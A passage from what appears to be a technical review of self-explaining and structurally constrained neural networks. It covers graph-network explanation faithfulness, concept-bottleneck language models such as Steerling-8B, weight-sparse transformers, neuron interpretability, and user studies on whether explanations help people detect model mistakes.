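Other extensions avoid the problem by using inputs that already have meanings. *Interpretable Models for Granger Causality Using Self-explaining Neural Networks* (2021) applies the formula to time series, to find which series help predict which others. *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation* (2025) applies it to decisions about how to allocate a mobile network's capacity.

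### Attention and B-cos networks

Ji and colleagues group self-explaining networks with attention and B-cos networks because all three multiply features by weights that depend on the input, then add the results. The three kinds of network constrain the weights differently.

Attention weights are zero or more and add up to 1. The output is $\sum_i a_i v_i$, where $a_i$ is the weight on word $i$ and $v_i$ is a list of numbers that represents the word. People who treat attention as an explanation usually look only at $a_i$. Suppose two words have weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and their values, simplified to single numbers, are 0.1 and 2. They contribute 0.08 and 0.4, so the word with the smaller weight contributes five times as much.

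In a network with several layers, $v_i$ also contains information from other words because earlier layers have mixed them. If the mixing made both values 1.5, the output would be 1.5 whatever the weights were. So although attention weights are part of the computation, a highlighted word may not be the source of the information.

A B-cos network replaces the weighted sum in each neuron. If $w$ is the neuron's weight vector, scaled to length 1, the neuron computes

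$$|\cos(x, w)|^{B-1}\; w^T x$$

where $\cos(x, w)$ is 1 when the input points in the same direction as the weights and 0 when it is at right angles to them. With $B$ above 1, a neuron responds strongly only to inputs that resemble its weights. For any given input, the cosine factor is just a number, so all the layers multiply out to a single table of weights and $f(x) = W(x)\,x$. The contributions of the pixels add up exactly to the output, without any penalty.

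But the weights still depend on the input. Take a single neuron with $B = 2$, $w = (1, 0)$ and the input (3, 4). The cosine is 0.6, so the output is $0.6 \times 3 = 1.8$, with all of it attributed to the first component and none to the second. Yet changing the second component from 4 to 0 raises the cosine to 1 and the output to 3. The explanation is an exact breakdown of 1.8, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that the second component didn't matter.

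### Networks that explain with part of a graph

Some of the most thorough tests of built-in explanations involve graphs, sets of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. A graph neural network updates the numbers describing each node using its neighbours' numbers, then makes a prediction. In most self-explainable versions, an extractor picks part of the graph and a classifier predicts from that part, as a selector and predictor do for text. Others compare the graph with prototypes.

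In *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023) tested four such networks on two sets of molecules and two sets of artificial graphs. They gave each network only the part of the graph named in its explanation and counted how often this changed whether the answer was right. They then did the same with random parts of equal size. One network failed to learn the two artificial tasks, which left 14 combinations of network and dataset. The explanations preserved the result better than random parts in 11 of them.

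The opposite test gave weaker results. If an explanation contains what the network's decision depends on, removing it should change the result more than removing a random part, but this was true in only 7 of the 14 combinations. One network classified every graph in an artificial dataset correctly, and removing its explanations changed the result only 1% of the time, while removing random parts changed it 50% of the time.

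A network may handle incomplete graphs poorly because they differ from its training data, but the comparison with random parts controls for much of this. Christiansen and colleagues suggest that a prototype network's explanations may be faithful when expressed as prototypes but lose that faithfulness when translated into nodes and edges.

The training objective can also be a cause, even when training goes well. In *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) prove that common training objectives favour the smallest part of the graph that gives the same label. Suppose one classifier checks whether a graph has any edge and another checks whether every node has one. For a triangle, both output yes, and a single edge is the smallest explanation for both, so a reader can't tell from the explanation which rule the network uses. Removing that edge also wouldn't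 change the first classifier's output, because two other edges remain.

The same paper shows that these explanations work well when the label depends on whether a particular pattern is present, such as a group of atoms that makes a molecule toxic. In that case, the smallest explanation guarantees the prediction, whatever else the graph contains.

*GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) describes a more serious failure. In its example, a network must decide whether a graph has more blue nodes than red ones. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node, which are irrelevant. The extractor can count the red and blue nodes, then pass the classifier the violet node as the explanation if there are more blue nodes, and the green node if not. The classifier is then always right, even though the explanation never includes a red or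 blue node. The team proves that five published designs can reach their best possible training score this way.

Existing tests often miss this. Suppose a graph has three red nodes and two blue ones, so the explanation is the green node. Removing edges doesn't change the counts. Removing everything except the green node leaves no red and no blue nodes, a tie, and the extractor picks green again. The team's own test, EST, tries many graphs between the explanation and the full graph:

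$$\text{EST}(R, G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(f(G), f(G')\big)$$

Here $R$ is the explanation, $G$ is the full graph, and $d$ is the difference between two predictions. One such graph contains the green, violet and blue nodes but no red ones. The prediction changes, so the explanation fails the test.

The team deliberately trained three designs to give irrelevant explanations, and accuracy never fell by more than two percentage points. On the coloured graphs, one older test rejected at most 3% of these explanations, while EST rejected about half, and more when it tried more graphs. EST can also reject a faithful explanation if the partial graph is too unlike the training data.

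Networks also learned such explanations without being pushed towards them, although the team had chosen settings that favour small explanations. On handwritten digits converted to graphs, one design was 86.8% accurate while highlighting background pixels, and EST rejected 99.5% of its explanations. Another design was 94.7% accurate and mostly highlighted the digit, and EST rejected 2.4% of its explanations. On film reviews, the second design always passed because it highlighted the whole review, which is uninformative as an explanation.

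Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, ran graph networks again on their own explanations and often got different ones. Edges that really determined the label mostly kept their scores. The scores of other edges depended on their neighbours, which the first explanation had altered. The paper's remedy lowers the score of any edge that changes between the two runs:

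$$\tilde{m} = \max\big(0,\ (1 - \eta\,|m_1 - m_2|)\, m_1\big)$$

With $\eta = 1$, an edge that drops from 0.9 to 0.3 gets a new score of 0.36, while an edge that stays at 0.8 keeps that score. The revised explanations agree better with the known right answers. But the classifier made its prediction with the first edge at 0.9, so the explanation shown to the reader is cleaner than the one the network used.

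### Three questions for every design

These cases suggest asking, for any design, whether the prediction depends on the explanation, whether it also depends on anything else, and whether the parts of the explanation are labeled accurately.

| Design and what it shows | Does the prediction depend on it? | On nothing else? | Do the parts mean what their labels say? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive network: curves | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the inputs are meaningful |
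| Kolmogorov–Arnold network: stacked curves | Yes | Yes | Inner curves have no meaning alone |
| Monotonic network: a rule | Only within the rule's limits | No | Yes |
| Hamiltonian network: learned energy | Yes | Yes | It may differ from the true energy |
| Correction layer: raw outputs and correction | Yes | Yes | Not if training ignores the raw outputs |
| Unrolled algorithm: drafts | Yes | No, each layer also uses the signal | Mostly |
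| Concept bottleneck: scores | Yes | Yes | Not if they leak |
| Bottleneck with unnamed neurons: named scores | Partly | No | Not if they leak |
| Prototype network: matched pictures | Yes | Only if it shows all of them | Not guaranteed |
| Causal concept graph: concepts and arrows | Yes | No, the image also has an effect | Arrows may be wrong |
| Interchange intervention training: causal model | As far as swaps succeed | As far as swaps succeed | As far as swaps succeed |
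| Self-explaining network: scores and weights | Yes | Yes | Concepts have no names |
| Attention: weights | Usually | No, values matter too | Not after words have mixed |
| B-cos network: contributions | Yes | Yes | As a breakdown, not as effects |
| Selector and predictor: part of the input | Yes | Yes, with strict masks | Not if they encode |
| SUWR: features revealed in steps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
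| Graph extractor: part of the graph | Yes | Yes, with strict masks | Not if it encodes |
| Predict-then-explain: a sentence | No | No | Not guaranteed |
| Explain-then-predict: a sentence | Yes | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| Chain of thought: written reasoning | Sometimes | No | Not guaranteed |
| Natural language autoencoder: a description | No | No | Individual claims may be false |

An engineer can usually answer the first two questions from the architecture. Answering the last one generally requires data, because the same architecture can learn faithful or misleading scores. Additive networks and SUWR do well because they show measured inputs and can't encode a hidden message in the explanation, though SUWR doesn't show how its predictor used the input values.

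### Why leakage and encoding are the same failure

Concept bottlenecks and selectors come from different routes, but both pass a message to a predictor, and both tell the reader what the message is supposed to mean. A concept score $\hat{c}$ should mean the concept $c$. A selection $S$ should mean only that the features in $S$ have the values $x_S$. The two failures are

$$\text{leakage:}\quad P(y \mid c, \hat{c}) \neq P(y \mid c)$$

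$$\text{encoding:}\quad P(y \mid x_S,\ \text{selector chose } S) \neq P(y \mid x_S)$$

In both cases, the message gives the predictor more information about the answer $y$ than its stated meaning does. Examples are a score of 0.97 for "striped wing" and a selector's choice to show "great" in a film review.

Puli and colleagues define encoding through a dependence of this kind. Espinosa Zarlenga defines leakage about the answer by the same comparison as the concepts-task measure, $I(\hat{c}, y) > I(c, y)$. Leakage in that sense always implies the inequality above, because

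$$I(\hat{c}, y \mid c) = I\big((\hat{c}, c), y\big) - I(c, y) \geq I(\hat{c}, y) - I(c, y) > 0$$

Comparing the total information in a score and its concept can miss a leak, because a noisy score can lose some of the concept's information and still add information the concept doesn't contain.

The cause is also the same. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that training requires each score to predict its concept but doesn't stop the score from carrying other information. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that recognises men partly by encoding the name of a basketball team in its score for "young". The green and violet nodes also carry useful information under an irrelevant label.

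Measuring leakage requires people to label examples, because people decide what a concept such as "young" means. Measuring encoding needs no extra labels, because the value of a selected feature is already in the data, although estimating the probabilities is hard when there are many features. The concepts that a self-explaining neural network learns come with sample images instead of definitions, so nobody can measure whether they leak until someone decides what each one is supposed to mean.

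## Can large language models be built from readable parts?

Naming the concepts is much harder for a language model than for a network that recognises birds, because the model has to handle recipes, court rulings and Python programs. A radiologist can list ten features of an arthritic knee, but nobody has a short list of the ideas that text can contain. Writing also follows no law like the conservation of energy that designers could build into the network. Some designers use other models to draw up the concepts. Others don't name concepts in advance, but remove most of the network's connections so that people can trace the few that remain.

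### Concepts for one task

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, looked for an existing list of concepts that could cover general text and found none. One list has 40,000 entries, but they are common single words, which cannot express an idea such as ranked-choice ballot counting. Some other lists each cover one narrow task. Others come from post-hoc analysis of a trained network and may not match anything a person would recognise.

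*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) adds a concept bottleneck to a language model, using a narrow list of concepts that ChatGPT proposes. For a collection of news stories, the concepts are categories such as world, sport, business and technology. The method doesn't rely on GPT-4 to label the texts with concepts, as an earlier design did, and it can handle collections of more than 500,000 texts.

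A few topic scores may be enough to sort news stories, but they are not enough to generate text, which the design also covers. "The goalkeeper saved the" and "She won the final in straight" are both about sport, yet they need different next words. If only the topic scores reached the output, the model would treat the two sentences alike. As Madsen and colleagues explain, generative bottlenecks therefore add a channel of unnamed concepts for everything the named ones miss. With only a few topics on the list, this channel has to supply the grammar, the facts and most of the choice of words.

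### A library of 33,732 concepts

Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs, a company that builds language models with a concept layer, tried to make the list of concepts long enough for general text. A language model tagged 44 million short passages with about 14 million different tags. A program grouped similar tags into 80,000 clusters and discarded the incoherent ones. A language model then named the rest, and merging near-duplicates left 33,732 concepts. A smaller model used these concepts to label 1.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text.

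Because a language model can give a convincing name to a meaningless cluster, the team tested the names on people. Nine annotators saw only the words most strongly associated with each of 100 concepts. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of their responses and called the words incoherent in 17%. For 34 of the concepts, annotators then rated possible names without knowing where they came from. The library's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by people and 2.72 or less for names of similar but wrong concepts. So the names are about as good as human ones, but many of the underlying word lists are unclear.

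The resulting model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters. It is a diffusion model, which fills in blanked-out words a block at a time instead of always writing from left to right. Its main layers are those of an ordinary transformer, the standard design for language models. They produce a list of numbers $h$, and a concept module then splits it into three parts:

$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

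Here $\hat{k}$ is a weighted sum of directions for the named concepts, $\hat{u}$ is a similar sum for a much larger set of unnamed ones, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. The last layer multiplies $h$ by a list of weights $W_y$ for each possible word $y$, so the word's score also splits exactly:

$$\text{score}(y) = \hat{k}^T W_y + \hat{u}^T W_y + \varepsilon^T W_y$$

But the split would be exact for any choice of concepts, even random ones, because $\varepsilon$ makes up the difference. In the finished model, the three parts add up to the original $h$, so the module doesn't block any information. Its effect comes from training, which randomly blanks out some of $\varepsilon$ and penalises wrong concept scores. This makes it a soft constraint, unlike the strict bottleneck in the bird network.

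### What Guide Labs measured

On average, the named and unnamed concepts together accounted for 87.6% of the size of a word's score, but this figure does not show how much the named ones contributed. For example, if the named concepts add 1 to a score, the unnamed ones add 6 and the remainder adds 1, all the concepts together account for 87.5% of the total, while the named ones account for only 12.5%.

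Steerling-8B's low error in detecting concepts is also less impressive than it sounds. Its loss, averaged over all the concepts, was 0.002. If a passage contained eight of the 33,732 concepts, a program that ignored the text and gave each concept a probability of 8 in 33,732 would have a loss of about 0.0022, because nearly all the right answers are "no".

A test of the directions themselves is more informative. For each concept in a random sample, the team found the words that its direction favours most and had a language model rate how well they matched the concept's name. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5. Training never rewarded this match directly, so the result is reasonable evidence that many directions roughly correspond to the concepts they are named after.

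None of these measures would reveal leakage, a risk that Madsen and colleagues acknowledge. To discourage leakage, training sometimes replaces the predicted scores with the labels, but less often as training goes on.

The company's web summary, Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), compares Steerling-8B with open models of similar size on seven tests. The last column here is the average without the test of grade-school maths:

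| Model | Training compute | All seven tests | Grade-school maths | Other six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 | 44.4 | 52.9 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 | 13.1 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 | 17.4 | 54.6 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 | 70.3 | 60.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 | 67.5 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4 | 46.4 | 62.8 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 | 48.7 | 61.9 |

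The summary's claim that Steerling-8B outperforms models with comparable training budgets holds for LLaMA 2 and DeepSeek, but only because of its grade-school maths scores. The last stage of Steerling-8B's training used extra maths and code. LLaDA, which is also a diffusion model and used about as much compute as LLaMA 2 and DeepSeek, beats Steerling-8B by ten points.

These models differ in many ways besides the concept module, so comparing them doesn't isolate the module's effect on performance. To measure that effect, Madsen and colleagues trained much smaller models with and without the module. They report a small penalty that stays fixed as models grow. From these small models, they predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72. The prediction was fairly close, but it was for the concept model itself, so it doesn't show how well an ordinary model with the same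 data and compute would have done.

### What Guide Labs advertises

Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), describes a model that can trace any word it generates to its input, to human concepts and to its training data. The technical report qualifies the claim about training data. The method finds passages that resemble the output, which Madsen and colleagues describe as a stand-in for influence, not a causal account. A top-ranked passage may therefore have had no effect on the answer. The search also uses another model's representations of the passages, so a second network has to translate between the two models' representations.

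In a forum post also titled *Steerling-8B*, a critic argues that the training penalty tying the scores to labelled concepts could make the model look interpretable without the listed concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. The concept scores do enter the final sum, so they are part of the computation. But the module sits just before the output, and the layers that produce $h$ are as opaque as in any other model. If Steerling-8B recommends olive oil and lists "Mediterranean cuisine", the reader learns which topic favoured those words, but not how the model arrived at that topic.

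Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) advertises a way to fix harmful answers by suppressing the concepts behind them. Its example is a prompt that had led the model to write instructions for explosive devices. According to the technical report, suppression pushes the model's internal state away from the concept's direction and lowers the score of every word that the direction favours. Lowering the scores would make those words rarer even if the concept had played no part in the original answer. Successful suppression therefore shows that users can control the output, but it is weak evidence that the explanation was right.

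Guide Labs also introduced Clarity, a separate platform, in June 2026. Madsen and colleagues measured Steerling-8B and smaller test models, so their results are not evidence for Clarity.

### Removing most of the connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI constrained the whole network instead of adding a layer at the end. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, leaving only about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread one idea over many neurons.

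The team trained these models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a program. For each task, a search froze as many parts of the model as possible at their average values while keeping the loss at 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right continuation a probability of about 86%. The parts left unfrozen form the circuit for that task. At the same accuracy, these models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers that predicted code equally well overall.

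The smallest example closes a string of text with the right kind of quotation mark. After `print("hello`, the model has to write a double quote, and after `print('hello` a single one. The circuit works like this:

1. In the first layer, one neuron becomes positive at an opening quote of either kind. Another becomes positive at a double quote and negative at a single quote.
2. In a later layer, an attention head, which copies information from earlier words to later ones, uses the first neuron to find the opening quote and copies the value of the second.
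3. If the copied value is positive, the model writes a double quote. If it is negative, it writes a single one.

The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. When the team froze everything else in the model, the circuit still did the task almost perfectly. In general, freezing only a task's circuit severely damaged performance. So the traced parts control the output, at least on these tasks.

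A second circuit allowed a harder test. When a Python list contains another list, the model has to write two closing brackets to end both. Gao and colleagues found that the model estimates nesting depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. In an example with invented numbers, two open brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, one gives 0.1, and the model writes two closing brackets when the average is above 0.15. If the nested list grows to 20 tokens, the average falls to 0.1, and this mechanism predicts that the model will wrongly write only one. The full model did make this mistake on long lists. An unmatched bracket in a comment caused the opposite mistake. Predicting previously unseen errors is much stronger evidence for an explanation than plausibly accounting for correct answers. Similarly capable ordinary transformers also failed on long lists.

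The circuits are less simple outside their tasks. The quote circuit's four main components have 41 connections in total, most of which serve other purposes. The bracket circuit's channels have 283 connections, and components that the team left out of its description have another 1,217. The team chose the three circuits it studied by hand because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), finds that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights have a meaning of their own, which is not true of ordinary transformers.

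Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. The team also had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. As a way around the extra computation, it trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with layers that translate between their internal states. Changing the "quote type" in the sparse model made the ordinary one much more likely to write the wrong quotation mark. A similar edit in another task had a weaker effect. Used this way, the sparse model is a post-hoc explanation of the ordinary one.

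### The distance to the strongest models

Neither approach has produced a model close to the best systems of late 2026. Steerling-8B scored 8% on a standard set of mathematics problems, and even small open models from 2024 outscore it overall. GPT-6 Astra can solve competition problems without writing out intermediate steps. The weight-sparse models only continue Python code, and Gao and colleagues consider it infeasible to build a frontier model this way, though they hope to reach the level of GPT-3, which dates from 2020.

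A concept module would take far fewer resources to scale. It makes up about 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters, and with the same concept library it would make up under 1% of a frontier model's. But the module would still explain only the last step of a much longer computation. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted away from breaking whole networks into readable parts and towards more immediate safety work. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

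### Are ordinary networks readable already?

This work assumes that the neurons of an ordinary language model are hard to read. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by using each neuron for several unrelated concepts. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition and that people can now understand most neurons.

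Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, tested part of this view in the Anthropic Fellows programme. They studied what a neuron adds to the model's output, whereas earlier researchers mostly studied which texts activate it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds to questions on two seemingly unrelated topics, a password-cracking tool and the Gospels. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, because the tool is called John the Ripper and the fourth Gospel is John's. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

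Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that only a small share of neurons matters at any moment. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the specialised blocks of a 35-billion-parameter model, its loss rose by only 2.9%. Given a short description of a neuron, another model was also 95% accurate at distinguishing passages that activate the neuron from random text. This test is fairly easy, because random text is rarely related to the neuron's subject. However, some neurons had several unrelated functions.

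Even a small share of a large model's neurons can be a large number. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but their number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. A person could understand every one of those neurons and still be unable to follow how they produced a word. Similarly, Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of them represent related ideas.

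If these findings hold for larger models, researchers may be able to find units with a recognisable meaning without retraining a network or training a second one to untangle it. They also would not need a concept library to influence what a model writes. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap steer models with ordinary neurons about as well as with trained methods, though the neurons are usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text.

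Structural constraints offer some things that readable neurons would not. Descriptions of neurons are post-hoc, so each one has to be tested separately and may still fail on unfamiliar text. A strict bottleneck guarantees that everything reaching the output passes through its scores, although those scores can leak information beyond the concepts they are named for. Even when the meaning of every neuron is known, a person still has to trace the connections between them, and weight sparsity limits how many there are. The quote circuit is easy to check because it has only nine connections as well as two readable neurons.

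## Do structural constraints help people check predictions?

People can fail to notice that a prediction is wrong even when they can read every part of the computation behind it. Comparing an explanation with the network shows whether the explanation is faithful, but only experiments with people can show whether it helps them decide when to trust a prediction. Most experiments on structural constraints used simple additive models or image networks with prototypes. They showed that people can more easily predict the outputs of some readable models, but few showed that people caught more of a model's mistakes.

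### Measures of checking

In a forward simulation test, a person predicts what the model will output. If the person guesses $1 million and the model's answer is $1.1 million, the simulation error is $100,000. A detection test counts how many of the model's wrong predictions a person rejects, and the number the person accepts measures overreliance. Researchers can also measure how often the person's final decision is right, or ask people to rate how clear or trustworthy an explanation seems.

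These measures can point in different directions. Suppose a model makes 100 predictions and 80 are right (all the numbers are invented):

| | Without an explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions accepted | 78 | 80 |
| Wrong predictions accepted | 15 | 19 |
| All predictions accepted | 93 | 99 |
| Wrong predictions rejected | 5 | 1 |
| Right final decisions, if the person corrects every wrong prediction they reject | 83 | 81 |

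With this explanation, people accepted 95% of the wrong predictions, up from 75%, and final accuracy fell from 83% to 81%. The explanation would look like a success if only acceptance were measured, because acceptance rose from 93 to 99.

The result also depends on what people do after rejecting a prediction. If they find the right answer in a share $c$ of the cases where they reject a wrong one, the number of right decisions is

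$$78 + 5c \quad \text{without the explanation}, \qquad 80 + c \quad \text{with it}$$

The two are equal at $c = 0.5$, so this explanation does harm only if people can correct more than half of the mistakes they catch. When there are two possible answers, rejecting the wrong one leaves the right one, so $c = 1$. With 200 species of bird, a beginner who correctly rejects a prediction may not know which species is right.

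### Predicting what a model will do

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments with a total of 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression. A linear regression is much simpler than a neural network, so the experiments test readability under nearly ideal conditions.

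One version of the model used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, while another used eight features. Some participants saw the coefficients, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, and others did not. Everyone saw the same facts about each apartment and the same predictions, so any difference between the groups came from how the team presented the model.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then judged twelve new ones. Each time, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. A comparison group had no model. People who saw the smaller model's two coefficients guessed its predictions best, while those who saw all eight coefficients of the larger model did worse than people who saw none. An additive network shows a whole curve for each input, so the predictions of one with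 46 inputs would probably be even harder to guess, at least for people without training.

How a model displays its interactions matters too. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) compares two displays of how the time of day affects bicycle rentals, an effect that differs between working days and days off. An additive model with pair terms spreads the effect over one curve and seven heat maps. The paper's design, which fits its curves with small decision trees rather than neural networks, draws one curve for working days and another for days off. On the working-day curve, a reader can see that moving from 8 to 10 in the morning lowers the predicted rentals by 353. In the model with heat maps, the drop depends on several other features and is usually between 257 and 430.

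Twenty-five people answered only two questions with each display. They got 27 of 50 answers right (54%) with the curves and 17 of 50 (34%) with the heat maps. Most of the difference came from a question about how long the prediction takes to fall by 50 rentals, which ten people got right with the curves and three with the heat maps.

Everyone also used the curves first, after a warm-up of five questions about curves from a simpler model. The warm-up may have favoured the curves, although practice with the bicycle questions may have helped with the heat maps. The team acknowledges that it did not balance the order. The gap was larger among the 13 participants who rated themselves advanced or expert, at 65.4% with the curves against 30.8% with the heat maps, so unfamiliarity with heat maps probably doesn't explain the result.

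The study is reasonable evidence that separate curves are easier to read than heat maps, but nearly half the answers were wrong even with the curves, and the participants never had to decide whether a prediction was wrong. A model limited to separate curves was also less accurate. With the paper's default settings, its typical error on the bicycle data was 62.4 rentals, compared with 54.8 for a model with pair terms.

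### Does understanding a model help people catch its mistakes?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this with apartments for which the model's prediction was clearly too high. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The model adds $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of how few people would want three in such a small apartment, so its prediction is $700,000 higher than for an apartment of the same size with one bathroom.

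People who saw the coefficients had all the information they needed to notice this, yet they stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people who saw only the model's output. The second experiment, with 750 new participants and apartment prices scaled down to typical American levels, had the same result. In both experiments, the smaller transparent model was the easiest to simulate, but people who used it did not follow it more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have made their estimates more accurate.

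Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons. The coefficients may have distracted people from the strange layout. Also, people who could not see the coefficients tended to assume the model would take the layout into account, so they guessed too low when predicting its output. That guess was still on the screen when they gave their own estimate, and may have pulled the estimate down towards a more sensible price.

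The third experiment changed the order. Its 1,000 participants estimated all the prices before they learned that there was a model, then saw its predictions and revised their estimates. The team measured the revision by the weight of advice:

$$\frac{|\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}|}{|\text{model's prediction} - \text{first estimate}|}$$

Someone who starts at $900,000, sees a prediction of $1.1 million and settles on $1 million has moved halfway to the prediction, which is a weight of 0.5. The average weight was about the same for the small transparent model as for the large opaque one. This time, people who saw coefficients corrected the inflated predictions about as well as people who didn't.

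Asking people to commit to an answer first may therefore protect them, but only if they do it before they know the model. In a pilot, participants estimated each apartment's price just before seeing the model's prediction. Those with the small transparent model gave first estimates that were closer to the predictions, probably because they had learned the model's price for a bathroom from earlier apartments and started using it themselves. A person's own estimate is less useful as a check on the model if they have learned to estimate the same way.

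In the last experiment, 800 people estimated prices without first guessing the model's predictions, which removed the low guesses from the screen. People who saw coefficients still did worse on the strange apartments. But when people saw a message about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, the difference between the groups essentially disappeared. This supports the idea that the coefficients distracted people. Such a message would be hard to provide in practice, because a real system would first have to recognise that a case was unusual. The team suggests training a second model to do this, or hiding the coefficients until the user asks for them.

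The researchers in this study used the coefficients to design the strange apartments, because they could see how much the model added to the price for an extra bathroom. Similarly, the asthma graph let people who were examining the whole pneumonia model see a flaw in it. These experiments tested only how well people judge individual predictions, not how well they find weaknesses in a model. The participants were also members of the public paid a dollar or two, not estate agents.

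### Judging matched pictures

Prototype networks present a different problem, because the person has to judge whether two pictures match. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested two of these networks, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, on photographs of birds. ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a tree of yes-or-no decisions about whether the photograph contains something similar to each prototype.

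For comparison, the team included BagNet, a network constrained to add up evidence from small regions of the image, and Grad-CAM, a post-hoc method that highlights influential regions. The 19 studies had 50 participants each, 950 in total. Participants didn't see the species names, so they had to rely on the explanations.

In the first task, people saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In the second, they saw explanations for four species and picked the species they thought was right, so guessing would succeed a quarter of the time.

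| Explanation | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Difference | Right species picked from four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 points | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 points | 33.8% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 points | 45.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 points | 71.2% |

The last column covers only photographs that the network classified correctly. With 50 people per study, most of the percentages have a margin of error of 6 to 10 points.

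The difference between the two acceptance rates measures how well people told right predictions from wrong ones. It was largest for ProtoPNet, but far too small to be useful. Suppose people used ProtoPNet's explanations to check a network that is right 80% of the time. At the rates in the table, they would catch about 9 of the 20 wrong predictions in every hundred, but also reject about 21 of the 80 right ones. Even if they corrected every mistake they caught, only 68 of the 100 final answers would be right, 12 fewer than if they had accepted every prediction.

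Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations make people trust even wrong predictions. The acceptance rates don't quite establish this, because no group judged predictions without an explanation. Such a group would have had no basis for judging without the names of the species. People may accept most of a computer's predictions, with or without an explanation. The results are stronger evidence that these explanations don't give people enough information to recognise a mistake.

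Grad-CAM, the post-hoc method, scored high in the second task, but that may have little to do with people checking the network's predictions. On photographs that the network got wrong, people picked the right species 26.4% of the time, which is no better than guessing. When the team asked which species the network had predicted for such photographs, people were right 53.6% of the time. So people could often recognise the network's choice, and in the last column of the table that choice was always the right species. The team did not run the four-way task for the prototype networks on wrong predictions.

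People answered 86.5% of the questions about a simple decision tree correctly, so ProtoTree's poor results were not due to misunderstanding decision trees. The more likely problem was the matches between image parts. People's ratings of how similar two parts looked had almost no correlation (0.06) with ProtoTree's similarity scores, and no significant correlation with ProtoPNet's. Hoffmann and colleagues had shown that a prototype network can match pictures for reasons people can't see, and these ratings suggest that people's judgments of similarity differ from the networks' scores even when nobody tampers with the photographs.

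*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises these tests for hiding the similarity scores, for showing the prototypes separately for each species although the network compares them all, and for asking for fine-grained ratings, which people tend to give inconsistently. The objection about hidden scores is fair, because people who can't see the scores will count a weak match as much as a strong one. But Kim and colleagues left out most technical details because participants in their pilot studies found ProtoTree's full explanations overwhelming. ProtoTree has 511 decision nodes, and its explanations can run to ten steps. A fuller explanation would be closer to the network's computation but probably harder to use.

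*This Looks Like Those* (2023) introduces ProtoConcepts, which did help people by illustrating each prototype with several image parts instead of one. People who see a single picture of a red wing with a white bar have to guess whether the colour, the bar or the shape matters, but with several pictures they can look for what the pictures have in common. In a user study, people's accuracy was 62.1% with ProtoConcepts and 51.5% with ProtoPNet, and the ProtoPNet result was not significantly better than guessing.

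### Doctors with and without explanations

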